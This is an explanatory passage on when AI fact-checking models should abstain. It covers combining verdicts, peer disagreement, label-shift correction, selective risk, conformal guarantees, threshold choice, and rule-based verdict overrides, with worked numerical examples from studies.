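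AI models that take advice from other models also have to decide how far to defer to them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o-mini acted as a judge with two other models as advisers. When the advisers agreed, it adopted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases on every dataset. When they still disagreed at the end of their discussion, it picked one of their two answers. Adopting the advisers' shared answer that often is safe only if they rarely make the same mistake. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

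### Ways of combining verdicts

The simplest rule is a majority vote. If three checkers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time overall. The checkers will be unanimous on about 62% of claims, and they are almost always right on those. They will split on the other 38%, where the majority is right only 85% of the time. A dataset that records only the winning verdict doesn't show which claims split the checkers. Altuncu and colleagues add that majority voting treats all fact-checkers as equally credible, free of political bias and equally thorough.

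Weighting checkers by track record avoids treating them as equally credible. If one who is right 95% of the time calls a claim false and two who are right 70% of the time call it true, the claim is probably false despite the majority. Bayes' rule gives odds of (0.7/0.3)² × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.29, that it is true, which is a probability of 22%.

Fact-checkers' track records are hard to get. They should come from claims that have since resolved, because scoring checkers by how often they agree with one another rewards conformity. Altuncu and colleagues report that the first attempt to weight fact-checkers by credibility had to use synthetic data. Their own scores draw on statistics about each organisation's output and on its political leaning, neither of which measures how often it was right. A good record on budgets may also be a poor guide to accuracy on epidemiology.

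If the experts give probabilities, a model can average them. This works well when they have studied the same evidence and weighed it differently, but it fails when they have separate evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, find different evidence, and each arrive at 80%. The average is 80%, but each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. A model also can't average most fact checks, because a rating such as Half True is not a probability.

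### Matching the spread of human opinion

Another approach is to train a model to reproduce the experts' disagreement. Baan and colleagues argue for this on tasks where people inherently disagree and no single label is correct. They object to the usual test, expected calibration error. It groups a model's answers by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Researchers often count the label most people chose as the correct one.

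A model that predicted people's labels perfectly would give the majority's label 60% when they split 60/40. But the test counts that label as correct every time, so the model would be right 100% of the time with 60% confidence, and the test would measure an error of 40 percentage points.

Baan and colleagues demonstrated this on roughly 1,500 sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about, including the one about the loom. For each pair, they used labels from 100 people. A predictor that reported the exact share of people who chose each label had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, did better, at 0.14. A standard adjustment that softens a model's probabilities cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03 but barely brought those probabilities closer to the shares of people who chose each label.

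They propose measuring that distance directly, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the shares of human labels. A model that assigns probabilities of 90/10 where people split 60/40 is 0.30 away. The adjustment reduced RoBERTa's average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22.

Matching the split in people's answers is a sensible target for the woman at the loom, where the only thing to find out is how people use the word "sewing". It is the wrong target for a political claim that will resolve, because the answer won't depend on how the checkers voted. A model can match a 60/40 split among checkers without being right 60% of the time once such claims resolve.

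Suppose ten checkers split six to four in favour of "true". If each is right 85% of the time and they err independently, the two extra votes multiply even odds by 5.67², or about 32, and the claim is 97% likely to be true. If the six all relied on one source and the four on another, equally good one, the figure is 50%. A model that reported 60% would be wrong both times. (Ten independent checkers who were that accurate would split six to four on only about 4% of claims. If such splits are common, the checkers are less accurate than that, their errors are correlated, or the claims are unclear.)

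Researchers can learn how much confidence a 60/40 split justifies by collecting claims that produced one and waiting for them to resolve. If 80 out of 100 turn out to be true, the calibrated answer for similar claims is 80%, even though that is 20 percentage points above the share of human labelers who judged them true. Baan and colleagues warn that one population's spread of opinion is not universally correct. In politics, a panel with different loyalties might split differently over the same evidence. The spread is still worth reporting separately because it can show users that people read the claim in different ways.

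### Whether to defer or trust the evidence

This section has so far assumed that the model has only the experts' verdicts, but it can usually read the evidence too and may reach its own conclusion. Philosophers have debated how much someone in that position should defer to an "epistemic peer", roughly someone just as likely to judge the question correctly.

Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. If you and a peer study the same statistics on whether the death penalty significantly deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s and reach opposite conclusions, you should think each of you is equally likely to be right. If you instead gave yourself a 70% chance of being right in every disagreement, then after enough of them you would conclude that you were the better judge without having checked any of the answers, which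 Elga considers absurd.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines two weather forecasters with equally good records who study the same data. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. He argues that each should move towards the other's estimate, and that they should come close to splitting the difference if they have excellent reason to think themselves equally likely to have erred. In his view, you must judge who probably made the mistake without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question, because otherwise you could dismiss anyone simply for disagreeing.

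You can still reject an absurd answer. If a friend calculates that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole restaurant bill, comparing that share with the total is a more reliable check than anyone's mental arithmetic.

*Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) objects that the equal weight view lets people's opinions override the evidence those opinions are about. Suppose the evidence makes a hypothesis 20% likely. You read it correctly and say 20%, while your peer misreads it and says 80%. Under the equal weight view, you should both move to 50%, however strong the original evidence was. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, and two people misread it as 70% and 90%. If they meet and both settle on 80%, their new belief is reasonable under the equal weight view.

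Kelly instead proposes counting both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently. On this view, a mathematician with a correct proof should still become less confident if every colleague independently finds the proof unsound. Kelly also denies that Elga's 70% argument applies, because a person who weighs all the evidence has no fixed policy of trusting their own side.

The dispute depends largely on how well people can tell that they have read the evidence correctly. Kelly thinks they have some ability to do so, though an imperfect one, while Elga and Christensen want grounds that are independent of the disputed reasoning. Developers can measure this ability in an AI model by collecting claims on which the model and the checkers disagreed, waiting for the claims to resolve, and counting how often each was right. This is close to Elga's general advice, which is to trust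 your own view as much as you would have expected, before thinking the question through, to be right in such a disagreement.

Elga's treatment of politics is a worse guide for a model. He answers the objection that the equal weight view seems to require people to give up their convictions on everything controversial by arguing that people rarely regard political opponents as peers. In his example, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about souls and rights, so Ann need not expect Beth to be as reliable as herself about abortion. A model that reasoned this way would discount checkers for disagreeing with its own politics. Judging checkers by their track records on resolved claims avoids this problem, because those records do not depend on the model's opinions.

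Philosophers have not settled how disagreement should affect confidence. *More hope for conciliationism* says that views like Elga's and Christensen's have had a largely negative reception. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that the equal weight view seems to undermine itself, because some peers reject it and so anyone who accepts it has to become less confident in it.

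Philosophers agree more about independence. Elga notes that when there are many peers, it matters how independently they reached their conclusions, and Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". If students believe something only because their teacher does, their opinions add nothing to the teacher's. Likewise, two fact-checkers who relied on one economist add nothing to that economist's opinion.

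### Suspended judgement as a position

When the evidence and the experts leave a question open, the natural response is to suspend judgement. *Suspended Judgment* (Friedman, 2013) argues that this means having an attitude of being undecided about the question, which takes more than lacking a belief either way. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it. Nor has someone who starts to consider a question, goes to deal with the plumber and forgets about it. Someone who forms no belief about how well spiders see because they are afraid of spiders is avoiding the subject rather than suspending judgement.

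A model that refuses a subject regardless of the evidence is like the person who avoids thinking about spiders, while one whose search stopped early is like the person who leaves to see the plumber. Abstention is a position on the question, so a model that abstains should be able to report what it examined.

Friedman also allows that someone can suspend judgement while favouring one side, so a model can abstain and still give the claim a probability of 70% without contradicting itself.

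### When the share of true claims changes

The result in the three-checker example also depends on starting from even odds. If only 20% of such claims are true, the starting odds are 0.25, and the same independent two-to-one split in favour of "true" gives a probability of 59% instead of 85%.

The starting odds that a claim is true can change once a model is in use. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look doubtful, and PolitiFact rates few of them true. Users ask about a wider range of claims. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on a post users had asked about, the verdict was "true" about half the time.

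Suppose a model is calibrated on a collection in which 8% of claims are true, and it gives a claim 50%. It now serves users who ask about claims of which 51% are true. The correction is

new odds = model's odds × (new odds of a true claim ÷ old odds of a true claim)

The model's odds are 1. The old odds of a true claim were 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, and the new ones are 0.51/0.49, or 1.04. The new odds are therefore 1 × 1.04/0.087, or about 12, which is a probability of 92%. The change is so large because the model needed strong evidence to reach 50% in a collection where so few claims were true. The same correction applies to its other answers:

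| Model's original probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20% |
| 8% | 51% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 99% |

Without the correction, the model might abstain on claims it has ample evidence for. A model moved in the opposite direction, from users' questions to fact-checkers' material, would be too confident that claims were true.

The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of true and false claims have changed but each kind still looks the same to the model as it did in the old stream. This is unlikely to hold exactly here, because fact-checkers select for more than falsehood. They may pass over dull true claims that users ask about, and users may bring false claims that are more plausible than the ones fact-checkers choose. If the new false claims are harder to spot, 92% is too high.

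Developers also need to estimate how many claims in the new stream are actually true, and another model's verdicts can't guarantee an accurate estimate. A modest sampling error changes the corrected figure only slightly. If 51 of 100 randomly chosen claims from the new stream turn out to be true, the real share is probably between 41% and 61%, and the corrected figure is between 89% and 95%. Label shift is the riskier assumption. Developers can test it by tracking the claims that the model originally rated at about 50%. If only 70% of them turn out to be true, the correction has made the model overconfident.

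## When abstaining is better than answering

A model that gives a claim a 70% chance of being true still has to decide whether to call it true. The right choice depends on how much worse a wrong verdict would be than no verdict.

### The break-even confidence

Many tests of AI models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance. It proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question, as some school exams do.

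Under their rule, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when its expected score is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is greater than t.

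For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2):

| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 |

The penalty grows quickly as the threshold rises, from 1 point at t = 0.5 to 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99.

Other researchers write the same rule on different scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has an expected score of p − t. The paper uses these scores to test models and to reward them in training, but warns that this incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its true chance of being right.

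C. K. Chow, who studied how machines recognise printed characters, published an equivalent rule for optimum rejection in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In a common version, the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the machine should reject whenever p is below 1 − c, which is the rule above with t = 1 − c.

A claim that must be either true or false has two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of c = 0.2, where the model answers "true" if the claim's probability is above 80%, answers "false" if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. The model doesn't need an exact probability, because 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. But errors near a cut-off matter, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*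 (2010) cites evidence that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong.

### Coverage and selective risk

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses two numbers to describe a system that can abstain. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk, or selective risk, is its average loss on those cases. If every error counts equally, a model's selective risk is its error rate on the claims where it gives a verdict.

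The table shows ten invented claims, sorted by the model's confidence in its verdict. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the model answers that claim and every claim above it:

| Confidence | Verdict | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 95% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 92% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 88% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 84% | Right | 50% | 20% |
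| 78% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 72% | Wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 66% | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 55% | Right | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve is jagged because there are ten claims, so one confident mistake raises the risk from 0% to 25%. It would usually climb more smoothly with thousands of claims.

At t = 0.75 the model answers the top six claims. It gets five right and one wrong, for a score of 5 − 3 = 2. Answering all ten would have scored 7 − 9 = −2.

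A threshold applies to each verdict, whereas a limit on selective risk applies to an average that easy claims can pull down. If a calibrated model answers nine claims at 99% confidence and one at 60%, its expected error rate is 4.9%. It would meet a 5% limit on selective risk, even though the 60% verdict has an expected score of −0.6 when t = 0.75. A developer who reports only selective risk can hide weak verdicts on contested claims among verdicts on easy claims about dates and vote totals.

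Neither risk (the error rate on the inputs a system answers) nor coverage (the share of inputs it answers) means much alone. As El-Yaniv and Wiener point out, a system can reach zero risk by rejecting everything. They also proved that in some cases a learner that must never make a mistake has to reject every input, even when a perfect rule exists.

### Calibration and ranking

Abstention reduces errors only if the model is less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones. If ranking by confidence were perfect, the seven right verdicts in the table would come first. Selective risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage, then rise to 12.5% at 80% and 30% at 100%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a system falls short of this ideal.

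A model that gives every claim the same probability can be calibrated, but it can't rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. If it gives 70% confidence to each of ten verdicts and seven are right, it abstains on all ten at a threshold of t = 0.75 and answers all ten at t = 0.65.

Another model might give 99% confidence to seven right verdicts and 95% to three wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, because its confidence averages 97.8% but only 70% of its verdicts are right. At t = 0.75 it answers everything and scores −2. However, it ranks every right verdict above every wrong one, so a cut-off of 97% would keep the seven right verdicts and drop the three wrong ones.

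A developer can repair the second model by checking how often its "95%" verdicts are right and replacing 95% with that rate. This doesn't help the first model, because any such correction changes the confidence of all ten verdicts together. Rabanser and Papernot show that adjusting confidence scores without changing their order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. In their tests on image classifiers, a standard calibration method made the stated confidence more accurate but barely improved the choice of which images to answer. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order of the scores.

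Learning that two fact-checkers relied on the same economist could change where a model ranks a political claim by how likely it is to be true. But some claims about the future can't be ranked any better. If ten close elections each have a 70% favourite, nobody can tell beforehand which three will lose, so the best available answer is to give each favourite a 70% chance.

### Guarantees from past claims

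Conformal methods use past cases to set a cut-off, with a mathematical guarantee about new cases. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and related problems. They complain that automated fact-checkers' confident mistakes look just like their correct answers, and include conformal prediction among the methods that produce something an outsider can check.

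*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to abstention. A developer collects questions with known answers, has the model answer them, and gives each answer an uncertainty score, such as how low a probability the model assigned to its own wording. With 99 questions and a target of answering 80% of new ones, the cut-off is the 80th-lowest score. The model answers a new question if the answer's score is no higher than the cut-off, and otherwise abstains.

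If the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. The model answers in 80 of those places, so it has an 80% chance of answering. This part of the guarantee holds even if the uncertainty score is useless. With a random score, the model would still answer 80% of questions, but abstaining on the rest would not lower its error rate.

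Xu and colleagues therefore add a lower bound on the share of the answers given that are right. If 66 of the 99 old answers were right, and 62 of those were at or below the cut-off, their formula gives a bound of about 76%, close to the 62 out of 80 that the developer saw. The formula treats the overall success rate of 66 out of 99 as exact, but with so few questions the true rate could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers their method let through were right.

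Some earlier methods limited the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. A model can keep that chance at 5% by answering one question in ten and getting half of those answers wrong. Xu and colleagues' bound is more informative for a reader who has just received a verdict, but it is still an average, so a model could meet it with 95% accuracy on budget claims and much lower accuracy on claims about a war.

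All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would make no statistical difference. Political claims are unlikely to meet this assumption. A new war or epidemic brings claims unlike the old ones, and campaigns change their messages. Developers can calibrate only on settled claims, which may be easier than open ones.

A calibrated model's guarantees can fail badly when the data changes. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examines eight supply-chain prediction tasks. The models were trained on data from before February 2020, calibrated on the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested on the period after July 2020. Conformal prediction produced sets of possible answers that should have contained the right one 90% of the time. The success rate fell by only 0.1 percentage points on one task, by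 8.5 to 18.5 points on four, and by more than 70 on three. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks but could not show where the success rate would fall sharply. An adaptive method restored the success rate, but its answer sets were much less informative.

The assumptions behind the guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same, if the developer changes how the model runs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets and found that changing a model's numerical precision or the randomness of its output broke these assumptions.

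### Who sets the threshold

Someone also has to choose the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect real harms, but they consider this impractical because the harms depend on the question, the application and the users. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair in a test if the instructions state it. That is reasonable for comparing models, but someone who asks about a real politician bears the consequences of the developer's choice.

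A single threshold also treats all wrong verdicts as equally bad. Take the claim that a governor accepted a bribe. Wrongly calling it true accuses an innocent person, while wrongly calling it false hides corruption from voters. Abstaining has a cost too, because the user learns less. Call these costs A, M and U, and let p be the probability that the claim is true. Then the best policy is to

- say "true" if (1 − p) × A < U, which means p > 1 − U/A;
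- say "false" if p × M < U, which means p < U/M;
- abstain in between.

The costs in this table are invented, with U = 1 for both people:

| | False accusation (A) | Missed warning (M) | Says "true" above | Says "false" below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More worried about false accusations | 20 | 5 | 95% | 20% |
| More worried about missed warnings | 5 | 20 | 80% | 5% |

If the claim is 88% likely to be true on the evidence, the first person wants the model to abstain and the second wants it to say "true". At 10%, the first wants it to say "false" and the second wants it to abstain. They agree on the evidence in both cases, so better calibration would not settle their dispute. Urgency also affects when the model should abstain. If the user is about to vote and the penalty for a useless answer is 2 instead of 1, the first person's cut-offs move to 90% and 40%.

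The harm a verdict can do doesn't depend on how the question is worded. Answering "true" to "the governor did *not* take a bribe" has the same effect as answering "false" to "the governor took a bribe." If a developer always required more confidence for "true" than for "false," the same accusation would face different standards depending on how the user phrased it.

If people can't agree on how harmful each kind of error is, a developer could instead limit how often the model abstains. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that limits the abstention rate separately for each of two classes, which here would be true claims and false ones. The developer then doesn't have to quantify the harm of a false accusation, but someone still has to choose the limits, and that choice implies a view about how harmful each error is.

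No value of the threshold t is politically neutral. A developer can at least set and publish a threshold for each type of claim, such as accusations of crime, before knowing whom a particular claim accuses. Critics could then dispute the thresholds and separately check whether the model makes more errors about one party than another.

### Telling the model the threshold

Once someone has chosen t, the easiest way to apply it is to put it in the prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026), Moon tested whether open models follow such an instruction. The study covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of post-training. Moon asked them 1,000 short factual questions and used 500 of these to compare prompts. In the prompts, Moon told each model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, and explained that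 it would earn t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The wording of the offer to abstain affected abstention far more than the threshold t did. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have stayed the same or risen. Without the line, raising t lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

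A model can follow instructions and still have a flat abstention rate, since one that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at every threshold of 50% or higher. But low confidence can't explain why models sometimes abstained at one threshold and answered the same question at a stricter one. Without the extra line, each version made decisions across thresholds that no fixed belief could justify, on 1% to 40% of the questions depending on the version. At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

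Moon also showed a model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

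A separate program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge whether its answer was correct. The program converted that judgement into a calibrated probability and passed on the answer only if the probability exceeded t:

| Threshold | Model decides, with the "I abstain" line | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Answers 7%, of which 82% are right | Answers 46%, of which 71% are right |
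| 0.75 | Answers 9%, of which 84% are right | Answers 17%, of which 82% are right |
| 0.9 | Answers 8%, of which 81% are right | Answers 4%, of which 89% are right |

The program scored clearly higher at t = 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. It was also helped by being calibrated on the test questions themselves. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with t = 0.75, it answered 29% and scored worse than abstaining on everything. When the two sets were swapped, it was too cautious. Applying the threshold outside the model gives control over coverage, but the quality of the verdicts depends on how closely the new questions match those used for calibration.

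Training on the thresholds helped only partly. After Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as t rose, but at 0.75 it still scored no better than it would have by abstaining on every question.

Moon did not test the most capable models or political claims. Stronger models seem to respond more to the stated threshold, t, though not well enough. Moon reports that four frontier models abstained more as t rose in a case study in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later paper by Kalai and colleagues, but all four still scored worse than always abstaining would have at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Kim and Jung also found an effect of wording in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026).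 They removed the right option from multiple-choice questions, and an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. A developer shouldn't assume that a model follows a stated threshold without changing the number and checking that the model's decisions change too.

### Giving a probability or a weaker claim

A model whose confidence falls below the threshold t can still be useful if it reports that confidence. If it reports 70%, a reader who needs 60% confidence can act on the claim and one who needs 90% can wait, so nobody has to choose a single t for both.

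Scoring a stated probability is equivalent to scoring a model's choice to answer or abstain at every confidence threshold and averaging the results. At threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and abstaining scores 0. A model that states confidence q answers at every threshold below q, so its average score over all t from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, its expected score is pq − q²/2, which is highest when q = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.18 if it states 60% and 0.16 if it states 80%. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief.

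Probabilities also have drawbacks. Kalai and colleagues note that they can sound unnatural, as in being "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. They can also do harm when applied to accusations. "There is a 30% chance that the governor took a bribe" may damage an innocent person almost as much as a verdict would, especially if someone repeats it without the number.

A model can also make a weaker claim that the evidence supports. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme automated this for factual questions. They took 100 answers to each question from a small model, Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4o group those that meant the same thing. Starting with the most common answer, they added similar ones to form larger and larger sets, and GPT-4o wrote a claim to cover each set. If the answers to "What is the largest US city?" include Los Angeles and New York, the weaker claim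 might be "a coastal city". They then used questions with known answers to find how vague the claims had to be to meet a chosen error rate.

When a small model was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, it first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. A broader answer, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. Only the answer that named Ukraine without a region was right. On SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions, less specific answers raised the small model's accuracy above the 38% scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model, but they conveyed steadily less information. The weaker claims did not always match the sets of answers they were meant to cover. In a small manual check, a person read each claim and picked the answers it covered. Of the answers picked, 81% belonged to the intended set, and the person picked 91% of the answers in that set.

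Political claims are harder to weaken this way because "Is this claim true?" is a yes-or-no question, and the only broader answer is "yes or no", which is uninformative. Jiang and colleagues left such questions out of one of their two datasets. The model has to weaken the claim itself. For example, it can replace the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory with the claim that US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin and that most of the available scientific evidence supports spread from animals.

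A weaker claim can also mislead even when it is true. "The governor has faced questions about bribery" is much easier to support than "the governor took a bribe", and would pass a test that checks only for factual errors. But many readers would take it as a hint that the governor is guilty. If the questions came from a single anonymous post, the model should include that in its answer.

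## Testing whether the evidence supports a verdict

A model that answers only above a threshold still needs a way to assess how well the evidence supports its answer. Automated fact-checkers make this a separate step. They find sources and assess what each one establishes before choosing a verdict.

### From claim to verdict

One claim that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) was that two men, both named, got eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. An evidence-based checker could handle it in four steps:

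1. Split the claim into assertions: two men threw bacon at a mosque, each got eight months, and they were the men named.
2. Search for passages about each assertion and keep the most relevant.
3. Judge whether each passage supports an assertion, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Combine the results. The verdict is "supported" if the passages support every essential assertion, "refuted" if they contradict one, and "conflicting evidence" if they point both ways and nothing resolves the conflict. Otherwise it is "not enough information".

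The relevant passage reported that "the pair" had each received eight months, but it didn't name them. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, labeled the claim supported and treated the missing names as a minor gap. The larger 27B version answered "not enough information" because nothing linked the named men to the event. The dataset's label was "supported". Both models interpreted the passage correctly but differed on whether the names were essential. The stricter reading seems safer when a claim accuses named people of a crime.

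The larger model was generally stricter about when to give a verdict. Given the same evidence on 300 claims, it gave 146 verdicts and got 81% of them right, while the smaller model gave 203 and got 75% right.

### Rules that can overturn a verdict

In November 2026 the same group published a study of a checker that doesn't take the model's verdict on trust. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 3.5 9B reads up to eight passages and returns a verdict, along with its assessment of each passage. A program then applies four rules:

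- Stance: a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the model itself marked as pointing that way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- Coverage: "supported" also requires the model to report that the evidence covers the claim's assertions.
- Conflict: if passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
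- Attribution: if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

A verdict that fails any rule becomes "not enough information". The researchers tried this on 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset built from professional fact checks, and gave the model the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected. Their counts imply these results:

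| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claims given a verdict | 87 | 69 |
| Wrong verdicts | 19 | 10 |
| Selective risk | 22% | 14% |
| Claims labelled correctly, including correct abstentions | 71 | 65 |

The rules withdrew nine right verdicts and nine wrong ones, which raises the score whenever a wrong verdict loses more points than a right one gains. If a right verdict gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the score rises from 68 − 57 = 11 to 59 − 30 = 29. Pavlíček and colleagues instead emphasise the last row, where accuracy falls by six points. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the sample is small and the researchers had used these claims while developing the system.

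Some rules were more useful than others. Across all 293 claims in the study, including some written from Wikipedia, the conflict rule withdrew five verdicts, all wrong. The stance rule withdrew nine, three of them right. The attribution rule withdrew ten, seven of them right, and the coverage rule never applied.

The attribution rule did badly partly because it relied on a list of trigger words. One claim was that officials had declared the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, by 11 March 2020. The model correctly refuted it using a passage stating that the county had no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered the attribution check, which blocked the verdict. Another claim, that 35% of revenue "goes to states", triggered the check because the program treated "states" as a verb.

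The stance rule caught a different kind of mistake. In five cases, the model correctly reasoned that a claim was false and marked the passages accordingly, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule changed these verdicts to abstentions, although the model's assessments of the passages indicated the right answer.

Users can't tell whether the model abstained or a rule removed its verdict. In 33 cases, the checker abstained on a claim labelled true or false even though the model had all the annotated evidence. The model itself abstained in 15 of these cases, sometimes because it did not take a simple step such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. In the other 18, the model gave a verdict but a rule removed it. Developers can tell whether to fix the model or the rules if they save the model's verdict before applying the rules.

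### Checking scientific claims condition by condition

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, February 2026) tested a stricter version of the first step. A language model splits a scientific claim into conditions and marks the critical ones. A separate model then estimates how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The claim counts as refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and as supported only if the evidence supports all of them.

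The system also abstains when its confidence score is too low. For each critical condition, it takes the absolute difference between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction, and the largest difference becomes the score. Using the largest is questionable because one well-documented condition can produce a high score while another has no evidence. In the bacon case, the jail sentence would make the score high even though nothing confirmed the names.

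Abdaljalil and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that abstaining substantially reduces errors, often by half. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, withholding the least confident fifth of answers slightly raised the error rate for all six language models they tested. For example, GPT-4o mini's error rate rose from 51.5% to 56%.

On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the same step cut errors from about 60% to 51%. But when the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system defaulted to a non-committal answer and scored 100%, which suggests that "not enough information" was the right label for every claim in the sample. If so, the test measures how often the system gave a verdict without grounds, but not how well it recognises claims that the evidence does settle.

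### When missing evidence counts against a claim

A source that doesn't mention a claim usually doesn't refute it. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked their claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims on subjects it covers, contradicted 1.2%, and did not settle the remaining 30.5%. A checker with only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", would have grouped the unsettled claims with the contradicted ones.

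*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) builds this distinction into a score. The method estimates the probabilities that a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, and counts only the first two as evidence. A neutral passage increases the model's uncertainty instead of making the statement look false.

Missing evidence counts against a claim when the claim, if true, would probably have left a record. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% probability and the sources would never report it if it were false. If they would report a true claim only 10% of the time, finding no report lowers the probability to about 47%. If they would report it 95% of the time, finding no report lowers it to about 5%.

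The Milwaukee claim could have met this condition even without a passage denying it. Health officials publish confirmed cases, so a complete official list for 11 March with no case in the county would be strong evidence that nobody had declared one. It would be much weaker evidence that nobody there was infected, since people can be infected without being tested. The checker would also need to have read the list, because failing to find it in a search shows little about what is on it. The origin of COVID-19 doesn't meet the condition, because investigators have not seen the laboratory records in which an accident would probably appear.

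### Four signals of confidence

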